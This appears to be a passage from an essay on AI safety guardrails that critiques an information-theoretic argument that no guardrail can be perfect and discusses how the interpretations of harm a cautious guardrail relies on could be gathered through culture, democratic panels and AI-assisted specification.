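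The first step assumes the conclusion. A system can have complete information about something external to it. Suppose a lamp in the kitchen lights up exactly when the heating in the cellar is on, and the heating is on half the time. The heating is external to the lamp. The heating's entropy is 1 bit, and the lamp provides the whole bit, so the two sides of Young's inequality are equal. Information theory guarantees only that the left side is never *greater* than the right. Young needs a reason other than being external why harm is different from the heating.

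Young writes the weaker inequality, with ≤, when explaining how to test the theory. That version is true of any two variables, so no experiment could refute it. In the proposed test, people label 1,000 medical emergencies as harmful or not. If the labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture only 0.4 bits, the shortfall would show that this system is imperfect, but not that every system must be.

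The test also fails to separate disagreement among raters from variation between cases. Young treats an entropy of 0.8 bits as high disagreement. Labels have that entropy if about 24% of raters call each case harmful and the rest don't, but also if all raters agree on every case and about 24% of the cases are harmful. When raters agree completely, that entropy doesn't prevent a specification from getting every case right.

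In a second argument, Young measures a word's ambiguity by the entropy of its possible meanings, and conjectures that if the entropy for "harm" is above zero, no formal system can guarantee that it matches the truth about harm. The hospital assistant's three interpretations, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have an entropy of about 1.3 bits. But the assistant can still safely send the appointment reminder without resolving the ambiguity, because the risk is below the threshold on all three interpretations.

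Even if Young's theorem were true, it would not show that a cautious guardrail must let harm through. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety and regards systems with a low ratio as more dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 100 actions are harmful, and compare two guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions rejected | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 50 actions, including all the harmful ones | 0 | 30 | 0.33 |
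| Rejects 18 actions, all of them harmful | 2 | 0 | 0.81 |

The guardrail that allows two harmful actions scores much better. The ratio measures how well a system classifies actions in general, while the worst-case rule, by design, misclassifies some harmless actions to miss fewer harmful ones.

Young's examples are more convincing. In one, an emergency ward can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries. Doctors can know every medical fact and still disagree about which choice does less harm. Young also allows that others could challenge the proof's assumptions, and recommends building systems that operate safely with incomplete specifications. The conservative approach tries to do this, so the recommendation supports it.

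The theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* is a sounder impossibility result, but it makes a weaker claim. It rules out a perfect guardrail only for some policies, and even for those it sets no minimum on the average error. The paper recommends that developers promise to stay within a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of promising perfection. That promise is compatible with an incomplete definition of harm, but somebody again has to decide how much error to tolerate.

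### Where the missing knowledge could come from

A wrong interpretation usually does less damage in a guardrail than in a system that pursues people's values. A system that wrongly believes people value videos of happiness makes those videos, while a guardrail that wrongly believes videos are harmful just blocks some of them. Designers can therefore include interpretations they aren't sure about. Bengio worries less about spurious hypotheses than about missing ones for the same reason. The difference in damage is smaller when refusing is dangerous, as it was for the person who needed CPR.

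Human culture, where Bengio would look for missing theories, also contains a great many interpretations of harm. Laws, novels, sermons and letters of complaint record thousands of ways people have felt wronged, far more than a team of engineers would think of.

But harms can enter the record long after people start suffering them. Americans had no common name for sexual harassment until the 1970s, though women had experienced it for much longer. A system that learned from earlier writing might not have treated it as a distinct harm, although a broad interpretation of harm, such as leaving somebody worse off, would have covered many cases. Harms from new technologies pose a similar problem, because nobody has experienced them yet.

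Bengio suggests clarifying which harms matter through a democratic process or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would require less from people than a full account of their values. For example, the Declaration forbids "arbitrary interference" with privacy. Citizens could adopt that article without agreeing on what "arbitrary" means, and the system could guard against any interference that is arbitrary under some plausible reading.

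AI systems could make such a process more efficient. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to propose new specifications, criticise existing ones and find cases where two candidates give different results. A citizens' panel could then consider only those cases. If 64 interpretations remained, six well-chosen cases could in principle reduce them to one. The panel could also stop earlier and keep several interpretations if its members were divided and willing to accept the false alarms.

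A panel can also settle questions that data can't answer, such as how high the threshold should be and whose interpretation gets a veto. Its authority depends on who sits on it. Children, animals and people not yet born don't vote, and a majority can outvote the people who suffer a harm. But because a plausible set can contain more than one interpretation, the panel could keep the minority's interpretation even after voting for another.
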